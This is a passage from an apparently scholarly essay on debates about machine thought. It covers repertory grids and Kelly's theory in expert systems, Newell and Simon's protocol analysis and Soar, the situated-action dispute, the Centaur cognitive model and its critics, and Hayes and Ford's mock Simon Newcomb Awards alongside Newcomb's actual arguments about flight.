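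Gaines and Shaw tested whether grids bring out what specialists know. Business consultants already had a method for setting up accounting systems that relied on seven distinctions. Gaines and Shaw collected grids from people with varying amounts of accounting experience and compared the results with those distinctions. The experts had produced the same seven distinctions without having been taught the method, and the comparisons also reflected how much each person knew about accounting.

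Ford and his colleagues found something similar when they interviewed a heart specialist about scans that show how the wall of the heart moves. His grid covered eight conditions and six constructs. Bradshaw and colleagues report that he mentioned the most important diagnostic sign, a pattern he called a "blue finger", only after completing the grid. They also found that specialists who compared three cases at a time came up with more interesting distinctions than those who just listed them.

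Dreyfus had argued that experts respond to things they have never put into words, and this specialist had apparently been doing so. But a structured interview got him to state the sign, so some know-how is easier to put into words than Dreyfus expected. The grid does not describe how the specialist recognises a blue finger, which is the part of the skill Dreyfus thought hardest to write down.

### Constructs in a formal language

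Kelly described his theory in geometrical terms because the logic of his time didn't suit it. In the 1980s AI researchers developed description logics, formal languages for defining concepts and working out which concepts fall under which. Shaw and Gaines showed that a construct fits into such a language as two concepts that exclude each other, with a third above them that marks the construct's range:

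- young ⊑ has-an-age
- old ⊑ has-an-age
- young ⊓ old ⊑ nothing

Here ⊑ means "falls under" and ⊓ means "and". The first two lines restrict "young" and "old" to things with an age, and the third prevents anything from being both. Unlike "not young", "old" applies only within the range. A program with these three lines can therefore distinguish things that contrast with young things from things to which the contrast is irrelevant, as Kelly thought people do. It can also combine "young" with "person" or with "wine", and attach different expectations to each combination.

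Expectations also require rules. Kelly's example was a girl who anticipates marriage. Her future husband exists for her only as the point where a few of her constructs meet, until a young man "plumps himself down on this waiting intersect" and she marries him. In Shaw and Gaines's version, she defines her ideal husband as young and rich, and a rule classifies anyone who fits that description as "my husband". The definition can't be false, but the rule is a commitment that goes beyond it, and experience may lead her to drop the rule.

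The program can reason about the ideal husband even if its records contain no men, because it defines the concept by properties rather than by a list of members. Rychlak would have classed this as mediation, since the program only combines distinctions it has received. But Kelly describes the girl as doing much the same thing, so if combining distinctions is mere mediation, so is much of human anticipation as Kelly understood it. Rychlak's best answer would be that the girl had made her own constructs, while a programmer or a specialist had given the machine its constructs.

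### Ravens, frames and relevance

Ford and Adams-Webber applied the range corollary to an old puzzle about evidence. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A white handkerchief is a non-black non-raven, so it seems to support the second statement and therefore the first. Yet hardly anyone believes that a person can study ravens by looking at handkerchiefs. The philosopher G. H. von Wright suggested that each generalisation has a range of relevance, and that only things inside it count as evidence. Ford and Adams-Webber asked how to find that range. They thought it could be determined from a person's own constructs, which a grid would record, but not from logic alone, because it varies from person to person and over time.

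In 1989 Ford took a similar approach to the frame problem, starting from anticipation. He wrote that people project the regularities they have observed into the future, so that "we continually glide from the past into the future" with earlier experience going ahead of us. On this view, people consider only the facts their constructs apply to, rather than starting with every fact about a room and ruling most of them out. Someone about to open a door thinks of the cat because "indoors or outdoors" is a construct she uses about the cat and the door bears on it. She doesn't think of the air pressure in the hall because none of the constructs she is using applies to it.

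This describes well what a solution would look like, but it helps an engineer less than it seems to. The engineer still needs to know how a reasoner acquires the right constructs and selects the few that are relevant, both of which a person has already done in a repertory grid.

In 1989 Gaines published an experiment that measured the value of that contribution. He and Shaw had been surprised that grids could produce complex expert systems from so little data. They suspected that specialists were entering only typical cases, describing them with relevant constructs, and giving the correct outcomes. To test this, Gaines took a published set of cases, added random errors and irrelevant constructs, and counted how many cases the program needed before it performed perfectly.

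| Cases given to the program | Average number needed |
|---|---|
| Typical cases | 6 |
| Carefully selected cases | 18 |
| Randomly selected cases | 90 |
| Cases with 25 percent errors | 326 |
| Cases with 5 irrelevant constructs | 641 |
| Cases with 10 percent errors and 1 irrelevant construct | 1,970 |

An expert who knows which cases are typical reduces the number the program needs from 90 to 6. The last row is surprising because a modest number of errors and a single irrelevant construct together did more damage than either a high rate of errors or five irrelevant constructs. Much of the apparent intelligence of a grid-based system therefore came from the person who filled in the grid, as Dreyfus would have expected. But the program eventually learned without that help, so for this problem at least, enough data could replace an expert's sense of relevance, provided that the useful constructs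 were among those supplied.

### One grid, several programs

The history of these tools gives reason to doubt that the specialist behind a successful expert system had been following its rules all along. Ford's programs, Nicod and ICONKAT, derived rules by measuring how far two constructs overlap. A simplified version of the calculation can be applied to the heart specialist's grid, which rates eight conditions from 1 to 3. If only a rating of 3 counts as having a feature, three conditions show a blue finger, and two of those three also get worse with exercise. No other condition gets worse with exercise. So the rule "if it gets worse with exercise, there is a blue finger" holds in every case, while the reverse holds in two cases out of three.

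Another method compares new cases directly with old ones, without using rules. Suppose a new patient's scans are rated 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 on the six constructs. The specialist rated the heart with a poor blood supply 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 3, which differs by a single point. Every other condition in the grid differs by at least two, so the program suggests a poor blood supply. Gaines and Shaw started by extracting rules, largely because the expert-system software of the time required them. They later concluded that this step was unnecessary and that direct comparison worked better. They added that an observer may see patterns in what people do and call them rules, but shouldn't infer that the rules produced the behaviour.

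Dreyfus had said much the same about the grandmaster and the beginner's rules. Gaines and Shaw's result supports him about rules but not about computation in general, because comparing cases by adding up their differences is also an algorithm. Both methods can work from the same grid, so good advice from either doesn't show which one the specialist uses, or whether he uses a third that nobody has programmed.

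Adams-Webber drew a more limited conclusion in 1990, arguing that the success of these tools showed that Kelly's theory could provide a foundation for cognitive psychology. This seems right, because the programmers had made the theory exact enough to run, and the distinctions that specialists reported were enough to reproduce some of their judgements. Most theories of personality can't offer as much. Gaines and Shaw agreed with him but warned against treating Kelly's theory as just another information-processing account of the mind. They read the corollaries as a way of analysing anticipation, which many different processes might carry out.

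Kelly had made a related point in a passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote. He wrote that truth "can be approached by simulation and by simulation only", and that people simulate their parents, their gods and even themselves. He had no objection to machines that simulate, but he held that scientists build them to simulate theories about people, and that the theories in turn simulate the people. A program that works well is then evidence that the theory is coherent and useful, but someone still has to compare the theory with people.

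### Kelly and purpose

In a 1990 article, Rychlak interpreted Kelly as a theorist of purpose. Hayes, Ford and Adams-Webber opposed this use of Kelly in 1992.

Rychlak could find much to use in Kelly. Chiari and Nuzzo (2004), in *Anticipation*, quote Kelly's remark that "it is the future which tantalizes man, not the past", and explain that in his theory anticipation motivates people. They describe behaviour in his theory as a question that a person puts to the world. Kelly also insisted that people contribute the meaning of what they experience: "The substance which he construes does not produce the structure; the person does." This is close to Rychlak's complaint that psychologists had made everything in the mind a product of what went in. Kelly thought living creatures differ from other things because they can represent their surroundings, not merely respond to them. This allows them to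 interpret the world differently and try to change it.

But Rychlak needed more than this, because he used purpose to separate reasoning from anything a mechanism could do. Kelly drew no such line. He credited lower animals with constructs, and allowed that constructs could be "utterly inarticulate" or "vegetatively sensed". Chiari and Nuzzo take Kelly's idea of anticipation to include processes that people ordinarily call physiological, whereas Rychlak had told Glassman that the body has no purpose in regulating its own heat. Kelly also described people as moving in grooves cut by "the mechanisms he adopts for realizing his objectives", a phrase that allows for both mechanism and purpose.

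Kelly's view of how psychology relates to physiology is more damaging for Rychlak. He regarded them as two overlapping systems of constructs, each with its own range. The same event can have a physiological description and a psychological one, and he thought it silly to ask which science it belonged to. Glassman had said almost exactly this about his shivering and his thermostat. If Kelly was right, showing that an act has a purpose doesn't show that it lacks a mechanical explanation. He presumed that the universe "all works together like clockwork", though he added that people don't have to regard it as inexorable.

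None of this commits Kelly to the view that people are computers, because he described what anticipation does and left open what carries it out. Engineers had a way of thinking about machines that anticipate, which went back to the British psychologist Kenneth Craik. In 1943 Craik contrasted a simple self-correcting device, which acts only after an error, with a person, who can avoid the error. He suggested that people carry a small-scale model of the world and try out possible actions on it first. A thermostat turns on the heat only once the house is cold, but a heating system that had recorded how fast the house cools at night could predict the cold and light the furnace before anyone got up. By Kelly's standards that is a small step towards a person, though the system would predict only one thing and could not decide why it mattered.

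In their own work, the builders of expert systems had to deal with the question of why things matter. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised on infections, had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reasoning was that the drug binds to growing bone, this discolours the teeth, discoloured teeth are undesirable, and so the doctor should avoid the drug. The first two steps are facts that can be checked in a laboratory. The third is a preference, and Bradshaw and colleagues point out that evidence cannot supply it. If nothing else would cure the infection, most parents would accept stained teeth. Bradshaw and Boose therefore added a separate model of preferences to their system, so that patients who cared more about cost, or less about risk, could get different advice.

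Rychlak could have cited this as an admission that human programmers had to supply the aims in these systems. But Kelly's choice corollary suggests how a machine might acquire at least one preference that didn't refer to any particular outcome. Kelly thought people choose whichever alternative gives them more scope to elaborate their constructs. An engineer could write a program that asked whichever question would most improve its predictions, and it would choose questions in something like the way Kelly described. The engineer would have supplied the general rule, but the program's particular aims would depend on what it had already learned. Kelly presented the corollary as a fact about how people work, and he didn't say that they had chosen their rule either.

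### Thinking and feeling

Kelly refused to separate reasoning from the rest of the mind, and any account of him as a theorist of reasoning has to address this. He wrote that he had "completely abandoned" psychology's traditional division into thinking, feeling and willing. As a result, his contemporaries had trouble classifying him. According to Benjafield's *George Kelly*, some of them considered him a cognitive psychologist and others a humanistic one, and he resisted both labels. Benjafield also finds that Kelly and the German philosopher J. F. Herbart, whom Kelly named as an influence, both regarded psychology as fundamentally mathematical.

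Kelly's refusal to separate thinking from feeling and will creates problems for both sides. Programmers who adopted the repertory grid tended to use it for diagnosis and prescription, where a specialist's feelings matter little. For Kelly, a woman's affection for her mother was part of rating her as trustworthy, not something added afterwards. If he was right, a program that reproduces only the diagnostic part of someone's constructs models a narrow use of the system. Rychlak wanted purpose to be something extra that machines lack, but Kelly's theory has no separate faculty of will. In that theory, wanting, like fearing, consists in how a person's constructs apply to coming events.

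The clearest case is Kelly's treatment of anxiety, which he described as the recognition that events lie outside the range of one's constructs. Gaines and Shaw's later software could mark a construct as "inapplicable" to a case, and it would be easy to make a program report that none of its constructs applied. If such a report counts as recognition, the program would literally fit Kelly's description. Few people would call it anxious, but nothing in Kelly's theory supports either view, because he defined anxiety by the situation a person recognises and never had to ask whether anything other than a person could recognise it.

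## The case from cognitive psychology: programs tested against human behaviour

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, started from programs and compared them with people, whereas Kelly's followers had turned an existing theory of people into programs. In defending computationalism, they thought a program explained what a person was doing if it took the same steps and got stuck in the same places, and critics were free to offer a theory that fitted better. They did not try to prove that a machine could have a mind.

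### Thinking aloud

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) treated a program as a theory because it predicts which problems in a series someone will solve and how long each will take compared with the others. Their Logic Theorist proved theorems in symbolic logic. Finding its harder proofs by trying every possibility would have meant examining so many cases that their number would be hundreds of digits long. The program used rules of thumb instead, and usually explored only about fifty branches.

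Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving*, admitted that the Logic Theorist's success explained little about human thinking. Someone who can predict that a conjuror will pull a rabbit from a hat still doesn't know how the rabbit got there. They wrote that a program explains human thinking only to the extent that it solves problems by the same processes people use, and that there was little evidence that the Logic Theorist did.

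To get better evidence, they asked people to think aloud while solving problems, and analysed the transcripts, which psychologists call protocols. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, divides the method into four steps:

1. Work out from the transcript which facts and which possible moves the person has in mind. Newell and Simon called this the person's problem space.
2. Translate each remark into a move, which gives the person's path through that space.
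3. Look at all the points where the person made the same kind of move, find what they have in common, and write a rule that says to make that move in such situations.
4. Run the rules as a program and compare its path with the person's.

The last step is a strict test, because a gap that could go unnoticed in a verbal theory makes a program stop or go wrong. Simon and Newell also used it to answer the complaint that a word like "search" assumes a little person in the head who does the searching, since a computer can't run an instruction that depends on such a person.

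The first three steps leave more to the analyst's judgement. In *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, Waterman and Newell (1971) tried to automate some of this work with a program that inferred from people's remarks what they knew at each moment.

### DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

In one of their favourite puzzles, each letter in a sum stands for a different digit, and the solver has to work out which digits make the sum correct. The only clue is that D is 5.

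| Column 6 | Column 5 | Column 4 | Column 3 | Column 2 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | O | N | A | L | D |
| G | E | R | A | L | D |
| **R** | **O** | **B** | **E** | **R** | **T** |

There are 362,880 ways to give the other nine digits to the other nine letters. Someone who tested five a minute would need nearly a month on average, but many people finish within ten minutes. They can do so because some columns give away more than others:

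1. In column 1, 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries into column 2.
2. In column 2, L + L is even and the carry makes the total odd, so R is odd. In column 6, R is 5 plus G plus any carry, so it is more than 5. R must be 7 or 9.
3. In column 5, adding E and any carry to O gives O again, so E and the carry must come to 0 or 10. E can't be 0, because T is. So E is 9, with a carry of 1.
4. Since 9 is taken, R is 7.

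Column 3 then requires a carry from column 2, so A is 4 and L is 8. In column 6, G must be 1. The digits 2, 3 and 6 remain. Column 4 requires N to be three more than B, so N is 6 and B is 3, which leaves 2 for O.

Simon and Newell report that everyone who solved the puzzle found the digits in roughly this order. For their 1972 book, they also analysed one student's protocol remark by remark. A program of 14 rules accounted for about 80 percent of his steps.

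The match is close, but Newell and Simon had derived the rules from the same transcript, so some of the agreement was built in. The order in which people find the digits is also weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who avoids guessing has to follow it. Newell and Simon themselves thought that people adapt so well to a task that their behaviour mostly reveals the task's structure, and reveals the mind's structure only where the mind reaches a limit.

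The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess players follow one line of moves until they reach a position they can judge, then return to the position on the board and start again. The chess program MATER searched more efficiently by keeping a list of promising positions and continuing from the best one. Simon and Newell argued that people can't do this, because they can hold only about seven items in mind and need five to ten seconds to store another in long-term memory. This result is better evidence about the mind than the order of the digits, because people search this way due to their small short-term memory, not the rules of chess.

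Critics complained that Newell and Simon had tested their theory in detail on only three kinds of task (chess, logic and puzzles like this one) and had taken the problem space for granted. Simon and Newell conceded that they had only fragments of an answer to the second complaint, and gave an example of how much the choice of problem space can matter. A tennis club with 109 players wants to hold a knockout tournament with as few matches as possible. Comparing the ways to pair the players would take a very long time. But each match eliminates one player and 108 players must be eliminated, so every arrangement takes 108 matches. The theory described how people search once they have a way of looking at a problem, but not how someone thinks of counting eliminations instead of comparing pairings.

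Ohlsson says that psychologists gave up the method in the early 1990s for two reasons. It offered no systematic way to combine results from different people, each of whom might need a different set of rules, and psychologists had failed to find problem-solving strategies that everyone uses. He still considers selective search through a problem space the centrepiece of what psychologists know about how people solve unfamiliar problems.

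### One program for many tasks

Psychologists had produced hundreds of small theories, each fitted to its own kind of experiment. As a remedy, Newell argued in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) that a single program should account for many kinds of behaviour. Its basic structure would stay the same from task to task, which would leave less freedom to fit the program to each one. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird call this fixed structure an architecture in *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*. Newell spent the last decade of his life on one candidate, a system called Soar, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024).

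Soar works by rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". When its rules don't settle what to do next, it sets a goal of finding out and stores the answer as a new rule. Suppose a program of this kind is working on DONALD + GERALD and has no rule for choosing a column. It could try several columns in its internal model, find that one with two known digits yields a third, and store the rule "choose a column with two known digits", so that it wouldn't need to stop next time. People also get faster with practice, and Newell used Soar to model results on reaction times and logical reasoning as well as puzzles.

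A fixed architecture makes it harder to fit each result separately, since a change that improves the fit on one task may worsen it on another. But the modeller still decides what knowledge to give the program for each task, and can blame a bad prediction on that knowledge instead of on the architecture.

### Intuition as recognition

In *Explaining the Ineffable*, Simon (1995) also argued that programs could already model intuition, insight and inspiration, the abilities people most often thought no program could have. He thought intuition was simply recognition. An expert sees something familiar in a situation, which reminds them of what they have learned about such situations.

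The best-known evidence came from experiments that Simon ran with William Chase in the early 1970s. A chess master and a beginner each looked for five seconds at a position from a real game and tried to reconstruct it. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly and the beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner. His advantage therefore came from patterns he had learned, and Simon estimated that a master knows around 50,000 of them. A program called EPAM showed how recognition could work. It ran a series of tests on an input, with each result determining the next test, until it reached a stored item. If people do the same, they would be aware of what they recognise but not of the tests.

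This gives some support to McCarthy's reply to Dreyfus that people may be unaware of the steps by which they recognise something. It doesn't explain how a player comes to notice the right features, and the chess experiments don't show that the brain sorts patterns the way EPAM does.

Simon and Craig Kaplan had studied insight using a puzzle about a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off. The board has 62 squares left, and the question is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover it. People try one layout after another, sometimes for hours. The answer comes suddenly to those who notice that every domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Kaplan and Simon found that people solved the puzzle sooner when the squares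 carried the words "bread" and "butter" than when they were blank. They concluded that insight is also a search, for a better way to represent the problem, and that cues can guide it. This partly filled the gap that the tennis tournament had exposed.

On the topic of inspiration, Simon could point to programs that had rediscovered scientific laws from data, though people had selected the data. *Computer Models of Creativity* recounts that he cited his 1995 paper years later, when other researchers were discussing whether AI was a science or merely engineering.

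### The dispute over situated action

By then the symbolic approach had opponents within cognitive science. Researchers in the "situated action" school held that people mostly respond to the situation they are in, and rarely carry out plans stored in their heads. One of them, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, observed in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) that AI researchers treated plans as models for action. In the later book version she gave the example of a canoeist who plans a route through rapids, but once in the water has to abandon it and rely on skill.

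In 1993 the journal *Cognitive Science* devoted most of an issue to the dispute. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) replied that a canoeist who expects to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out. A good plan, they argued, includes ways of getting back to the route after avoiding a rock and keeps such emergencies to a minimum. They also objected to the inference that skilled drivers have no internal representation of the road because they aren't conscious of one. To turn left at a bend, a driver's brain has to extract "the road curves left" from a very complicated pattern of light. Vera and Simon counted the result as a symbol, by which they meant any pattern that stands for something and that a system can compare with other patterns.

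They used the Tower of Hanoi to show that a symbolic program could itself be situated. In a small version of this puzzle, three discs of different sizes sit on the left-hand peg, and the solver has to move them all to the right-hand peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. One program works from a plan. It sets the goal of moving the top two discs to the middle peg, then the largest disc to the right, then the other two on top of it. It keeps a list of unfinished goals and doesn't need to check the pegs.

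A second program works out each move from the current position instead of following a list. At each turn it finds the largest disc that isn't yet on the right-hand peg and moves it there if it can. If another disc is in the way, the program tries to move that one to the remaining peg. At the start the medium disc blocks the large one and the small disc blocks the medium one, so the small disc goes to the right. On the next turn the medium disc is free to go to the middle. Both programs finish in the same seven moves, but if somebody shifts a disc halfway through, the first program fails and the second carries on from the new position.

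Vera and Simon report that beginners often use something like the second method and move towards planning as they improve. People therefore do show the difference that interested the situated-action school, but both methods use symbols.

Vera and Simon made the same argument about programs written by supporters of situated action. Philip Agre and David Chapman's Pengi played a video game in which bees chase a penguin. It kept track of "the bee that is chasing me", which could be a different bee from one moment to the next, and Agre and Chapman denied that this was a symbol in the usual sense. Vera and Simon answered that by this reasoning ordinary words such as "this" and "she" wouldn't be symbols either. They also described Navlab, a driverless vehicle. In one version a neural network kept it on the road, but the network couldn't choose which turns to take to reach a destination, so a planner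 with a map took over at those points.

William Clancey, who had worked on expert systems before joining the other side, thought this argument proved too much. In a reply also called *Situated Action*, Clancey (1993) complained that Vera and Simon's definition put vending machines, cats and people into the same class, which made it useless for explaining how they differ. The objection is serious, because Vera and Simon believed that even Navlab's neural network was symbolic, though they declined to argue the point. If a network trained to steer counts as symbolic, it is hard to see what a non-symbolic mind would be like. Their broad definition made their position easy to defend, but they were claiming much less than Newell and Simon had in the 1970s. Agre (1993), in *The Symbolic Worldview*, and Suchman (1993), in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*, also replied.

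Clancey also made the more definite claim that people create representations when they speak, draw or imagine, rather than retrieving them from a store. Drawing on Edelman's theory of the brain, he suggested that groups of nerve cells organise themselves afresh in every act, so that perceiving and moving shape each other and neither comes first. He called these hypotheses highly simplified, and they were much further from a working model than Soar was.

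### The baby and the bathwater

Hayes and Ford, with the psychologist Neil Agnew, joined the dispute a year later. In *On Babies and Bathwater* (Hayes, Ford and Agnew, 1994), they present it as a fable in which an overzealous nanny wants to throw out Representation Baby with the dirty bathwater. They agree with the nanny about a good deal, including that AI had overrated planning. A driver going from San Francisco to the airport, for example, can find the right motorway and stay in the left-hand lane without planning a route. How much people plan, they say, is a question for experiments.

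They reject the further conclusion that people have no mental representations. They trace it to what they call the textual fallacy, the assumption that a representation in the head must resemble a text or picture that someone consciously reads. Cognitive scientists had never meant that. On this account, Suchman and the people she criticised were discussing different things, so she hadn't offered a better theory of plans. A canoeist's map is a plan that someone consults, while a plan in the cognitive scientist's sense is part of the mechanism that makes the canoeist act.

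Some writers had said that knowledge is located in the community rather than in individuals. Hayes, Ford and Agnew suggest an experiment with a plumber and a customer in a kitchen. When the plumber leaves, nobody in the kitchen knows much about plumbing, so the knowledge must have been in the plumber. They allow that what his thoughts mean may depend on other plumbers and on the language they share. But this is a claim about how representations get their meaning, and it assumes that representations exist.

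The plumber example is a good answer to the claim that knowledge is literally outside people's heads, but a weaker one to Clancey, who could agree that something in the plumber's brain leaves with him and deny that it is a stored description. Hayes, Ford and Agnew gave two other reasons for believing in representations: they explain how thought could occur in a physical world, and they lead to predictions that had mostly come true.

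### The same behaviour from different causes

Clancey objected to that second reason. He accepted that symbolic models could describe and even generate patterns of human behaviour, and thought them useful, for example in teaching. But he denied that this made them equivalent to the human mechanism. "We can model anything symbolically," he wrote, so a good model does not show that the thing it models works by symbols.

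Gaines and Shaw point out that every scientific model of nature has this problem. They are right, but this means only that psychology is no worse off than other sciences, which usually have several kinds of evidence for a mechanism. Newell and Simon did too, at least in principle. The two Tower of Hanoi programs make identical moves, so a record of someone's moves can't show which program the person resembles. But an experimenter could secretly shift a disc, or ask the person to think aloud, and the two programs would predict different results. Simon and Newell's research strategy also included looking for the brain processes that correspond to the steps of a program.

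Each further test rules out some rival mechanisms, but never all of them. Clancey's objection therefore counts against claims that a particular program is the human mechanism, but gives no reason to expect a non-symbolic account to do better. A critic such as Searle could accept all these results, since he had never denied that a program might go through the same steps as a person.

### Centaur

In 2025 the old objection came back in a new form, because a program predicted people's choices better than psychologists' own theories did. Marcel Binz and colleagues described the program, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices, and wrote them out in plain English, including the instructions each person had received.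 They then took Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers, added about 0.15 percent as many new ones, and trained only the new ones to predict what each person would choose next.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had held back. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56 percent for the untrained Llama and 57 percent for the theories psychologists had developed for the particular experiments. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the scores in the paper.) Centaur did better than the specialised theories in all but one of the experiments. After training on an experiment in which people chose between spaceships, it still made good predictions when the story was about magic carpets. It could also predict people's choices among three options when it had seen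 only two, and their answers in a logical reasoning test unlike anything in its training.

Newell wanted one system that covered many kinds of experiment, and Centaur does this remarkably well. But he and Simon also said that an explanation must be less mysterious than the thing it explains. Researchers can read Soar's rules, but nobody can work out a theory of decision-making by inspecting Centaur's billions of parameters.

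Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pressed this objection in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025). They tested Centaur on abilities whose limits in people are well known. It could repeat a list of 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and respond a millisecond after a signal, faster than any human can. Simon and Newell had attributed much of how people play chess to the limits of short-term memory, which Centaur doesn't have. If it predicts a choice that people make because they have forgotten something, it must do so by some means other than forgetting.

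Centaur may also owe some of its score to seeing a person's earlier choices when it predicts the next one, since people tend to repeat themselves. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had it make a whole series of choices by itself and found that it differed systematically from people. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in several experiments with an instruction to give one particular answer every time. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur largely went on predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It still performed best with the original instructions, so it was making some use of them.

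These results count heavily against treating Centaur as a model of how people think, but less against using it to find one. Binz and colleagues gave an example in which people chose between two products that several experts had rated. A simple theory was that people pick the product with more favourable ratings, and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that this theory got wrong and Centaur predicted correctly, since a better theory could avoid those mistakes. The mistakes suggested that people weigh both considerations at once. A theory revised to include this predicted the choices about as well as Centaur did, and it was short enough for a psychologist to read and test.

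## How critics and defenders described each other

Hayes and Ford portrayed their opponents in a fable as a nanny throwing out a baby with the bathwater. A year later, in *The Simon Newcomb Awards* (1995), they founded a mock prize to honour the silliest arguments against AI published each year. They named it after an astronomer who argued against human flight shortly before the Wright brothers flew.

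### A prize for silly arguments

Anyone could nominate a published argument by email, without asking the person who made it. Winners were to receive a small statue called a "Simon". The ideal candidate was an eminent scholar from another field who had missed some basic idea in computer science, and the best arguments used a technical point with "some, but not enough, insight". Hayes and Ford excluded silly arguments by AI researchers, joking that there were too many of them.

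They also ruled out several common types of argument:

- People have some quality that computers lack, such as intuition, creativity or "postmodern angst".
- AI has run out of ideas, or is a degenerating research programme.
- Early predictions failed, some problems proved harder than people expected, or programs fall short of genius.
- Success would make the world worse or lower people's status.
- An intellectual authority says so, especially a continental philosopher.

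These exclusions removed most of Dreyfus's case, which relied on failed forecasts, the charge of degeneration and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Hayes and Ford then said they couldn't find a really clear argument in his books, and gave him a Lifetime Achievement Award instead. The rules made sense for a joke about supposed proofs of impossibility. But they excluded some claims that were at least partly true, since even Lenat thought most AI research had stalled. The prize is therefore a poor guide to the overall strength of the critics' case.

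The nine nominees were Bringsjord, Collins, Dreyfus, Edelman, the neurobiologist Walter Freeman, Penrose, Rychlak, Searle and Maurice Wilkes. At least two don't fit the description of an outsider ignorant of computing. Bringsjord worked in AI, and Wilkes had led the team that built EDSAC, one of the first computers to store its own program.

The first year's four winners were Dreyfus; Penrose, for his argument from Gödel; Rychlak, for his argument from exclusive "or"; and Searle, for both his Chinese room and wall arguments.

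The citations are less dismissive than the name of the prize suggests. Hayes and Ford called Dreyfus's 1972 book the pioneering work in the area. They found much of *The Emperor's New Mind* "thoughtful, coherent, and entertaining", and credited Penrose with openly stating the strong assumptions his argument needed. They mainly criticized a passage about mathematicians making contact with a Platonic world. By then Penrose had published a second book whose argument relied less on that passage, but they didn't discuss it.

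They disagreed with their colleagues about whether the Chinese room deserved a prize, since some felt that an argument debated for more than a decade couldn't be truly silly. Searle's wall argument settled the matter. They could see his point even there, because a programmed computer is, in a sense, only hardware arranged in a suitable way, but they complained that he had inflated this "glimmer of insight" into a proof of impossibility. Harnad, Searle's ally on the Chinese room, had also rejected the wall argument. But Chalmers needed a careful definition of implementation to answer it in 1996, which suggests that it was more than silly.

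Rychlak got the harshest treatment. Hayes and Ford wrote that most of his prose was too incoherent to qualify, and they entirely rejected his argument from "or", correctly saying that it rested on a mistake.

Much of Hayes and Ford's citation for Searle is about his manner. They described him as clever, scornful of opponents, repetitive, remote from the details of research and too authoritative when he addressed the public. His argument could be sound even if all of this were true.

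None of the four winners seems to have replied in print to the award, though Penrose and Dreyfus answered more conventional critics in 1996. Philosophers of computing later gave two of the nominees a serious prize. *The Covey Award*, a list kept by the International Association for Computing and Philosophy, gives Searle as the winner for 2010 and Bringsjord for 2014.

### What Newcomb argued

Newcomb reasoned more carefully than the joke suggests. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a 1901 essay for McClure's Magazine, he declined to give a simple yes or no. He argued that a machine able to carry even one person would require the discovery of a new metal or a new force. He returned to the subject in an article for The Independent. Hayes and Ford date that article to 1901, but Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* dates it to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first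 flight.

Newcomb's main argument was that flying machines become harder to lift as they get larger. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a machine, its wings have 2 × 2 = 4 times the area, but it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the weight, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. Newcomb concluded that the smallest machines would fly first. He thought a watchmaker might build one that could carry a button around a room, but that enlarging it would soon produce a machine that couldn't lift itself. He pointed out that the largest flying bird he knew of, the condor, weighs much less than a man and reportedly has trouble flying after a heavy meal.

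The law is correct, and aircraft designers still have to respect it. But lift also increases with the square of the speed, as Newcomb knew, so a machine twice the size can stay up by flying √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. If air resistance grows in proportion to weight, it needs about 8 × 1.4 = 11 times the power. Newcomb calculated that an engine of the same design at twice the size would supply less than eight times the power. Larger machines therefore did need better engines, but he wrongly thought that inventors couldn't make them good enough from known materials. The Wright brothers flew with a light petrol engine on a frame of wood, cloth and wire.

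Newcomb also asked how a pilot would ever stop, since the machine stays up only while it is moving. Hayes and Ford answered, "Very carefully." Newcomb came close to the real answer in the version he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, where he noted that the pilot could tilt the wings more steeply but objected that this would increase the resistance. Pilots do roughly this when they land, because the steeper angle holds the aircraft up at a lower speed and the extra resistance helps it slow down.

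In the same chapter he wrote that nobody who had seen recent discoveries should set limits on future ones. He claimed only that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and forces would carry people long distances through the air. That narrower claim was wrong, but people soon remembered him for a cruder claim. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reported that he had called the flying machine a mechanical absurdity. Today in Science History also gives a much-repeated sentence in which he calls such flight insignificant "if not utterly impossible", but has found no original source for it.

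### What flight can show about thinking

Newcomb reached a false conclusion from a true geometric law because he made a wrong assumption about engines. Critics of Penrose thought he had made the same sort of mistake. They accepted Gödel's theorems but denied that mathematicians know their own reasoning to be sound.

Newcomb's example can't show that any other claim of impossibility is wrong. Newcomb had a good reply to people who expected flight because so many other wonders had come true. He pointed out that mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, and had finally proved that this was impossible by the permitted methods. If Hayes and Ford had named their prize after someone who kept trying after the proof, the name would have supported the critics. Readers can tell which case an argument resembles only by examining it.

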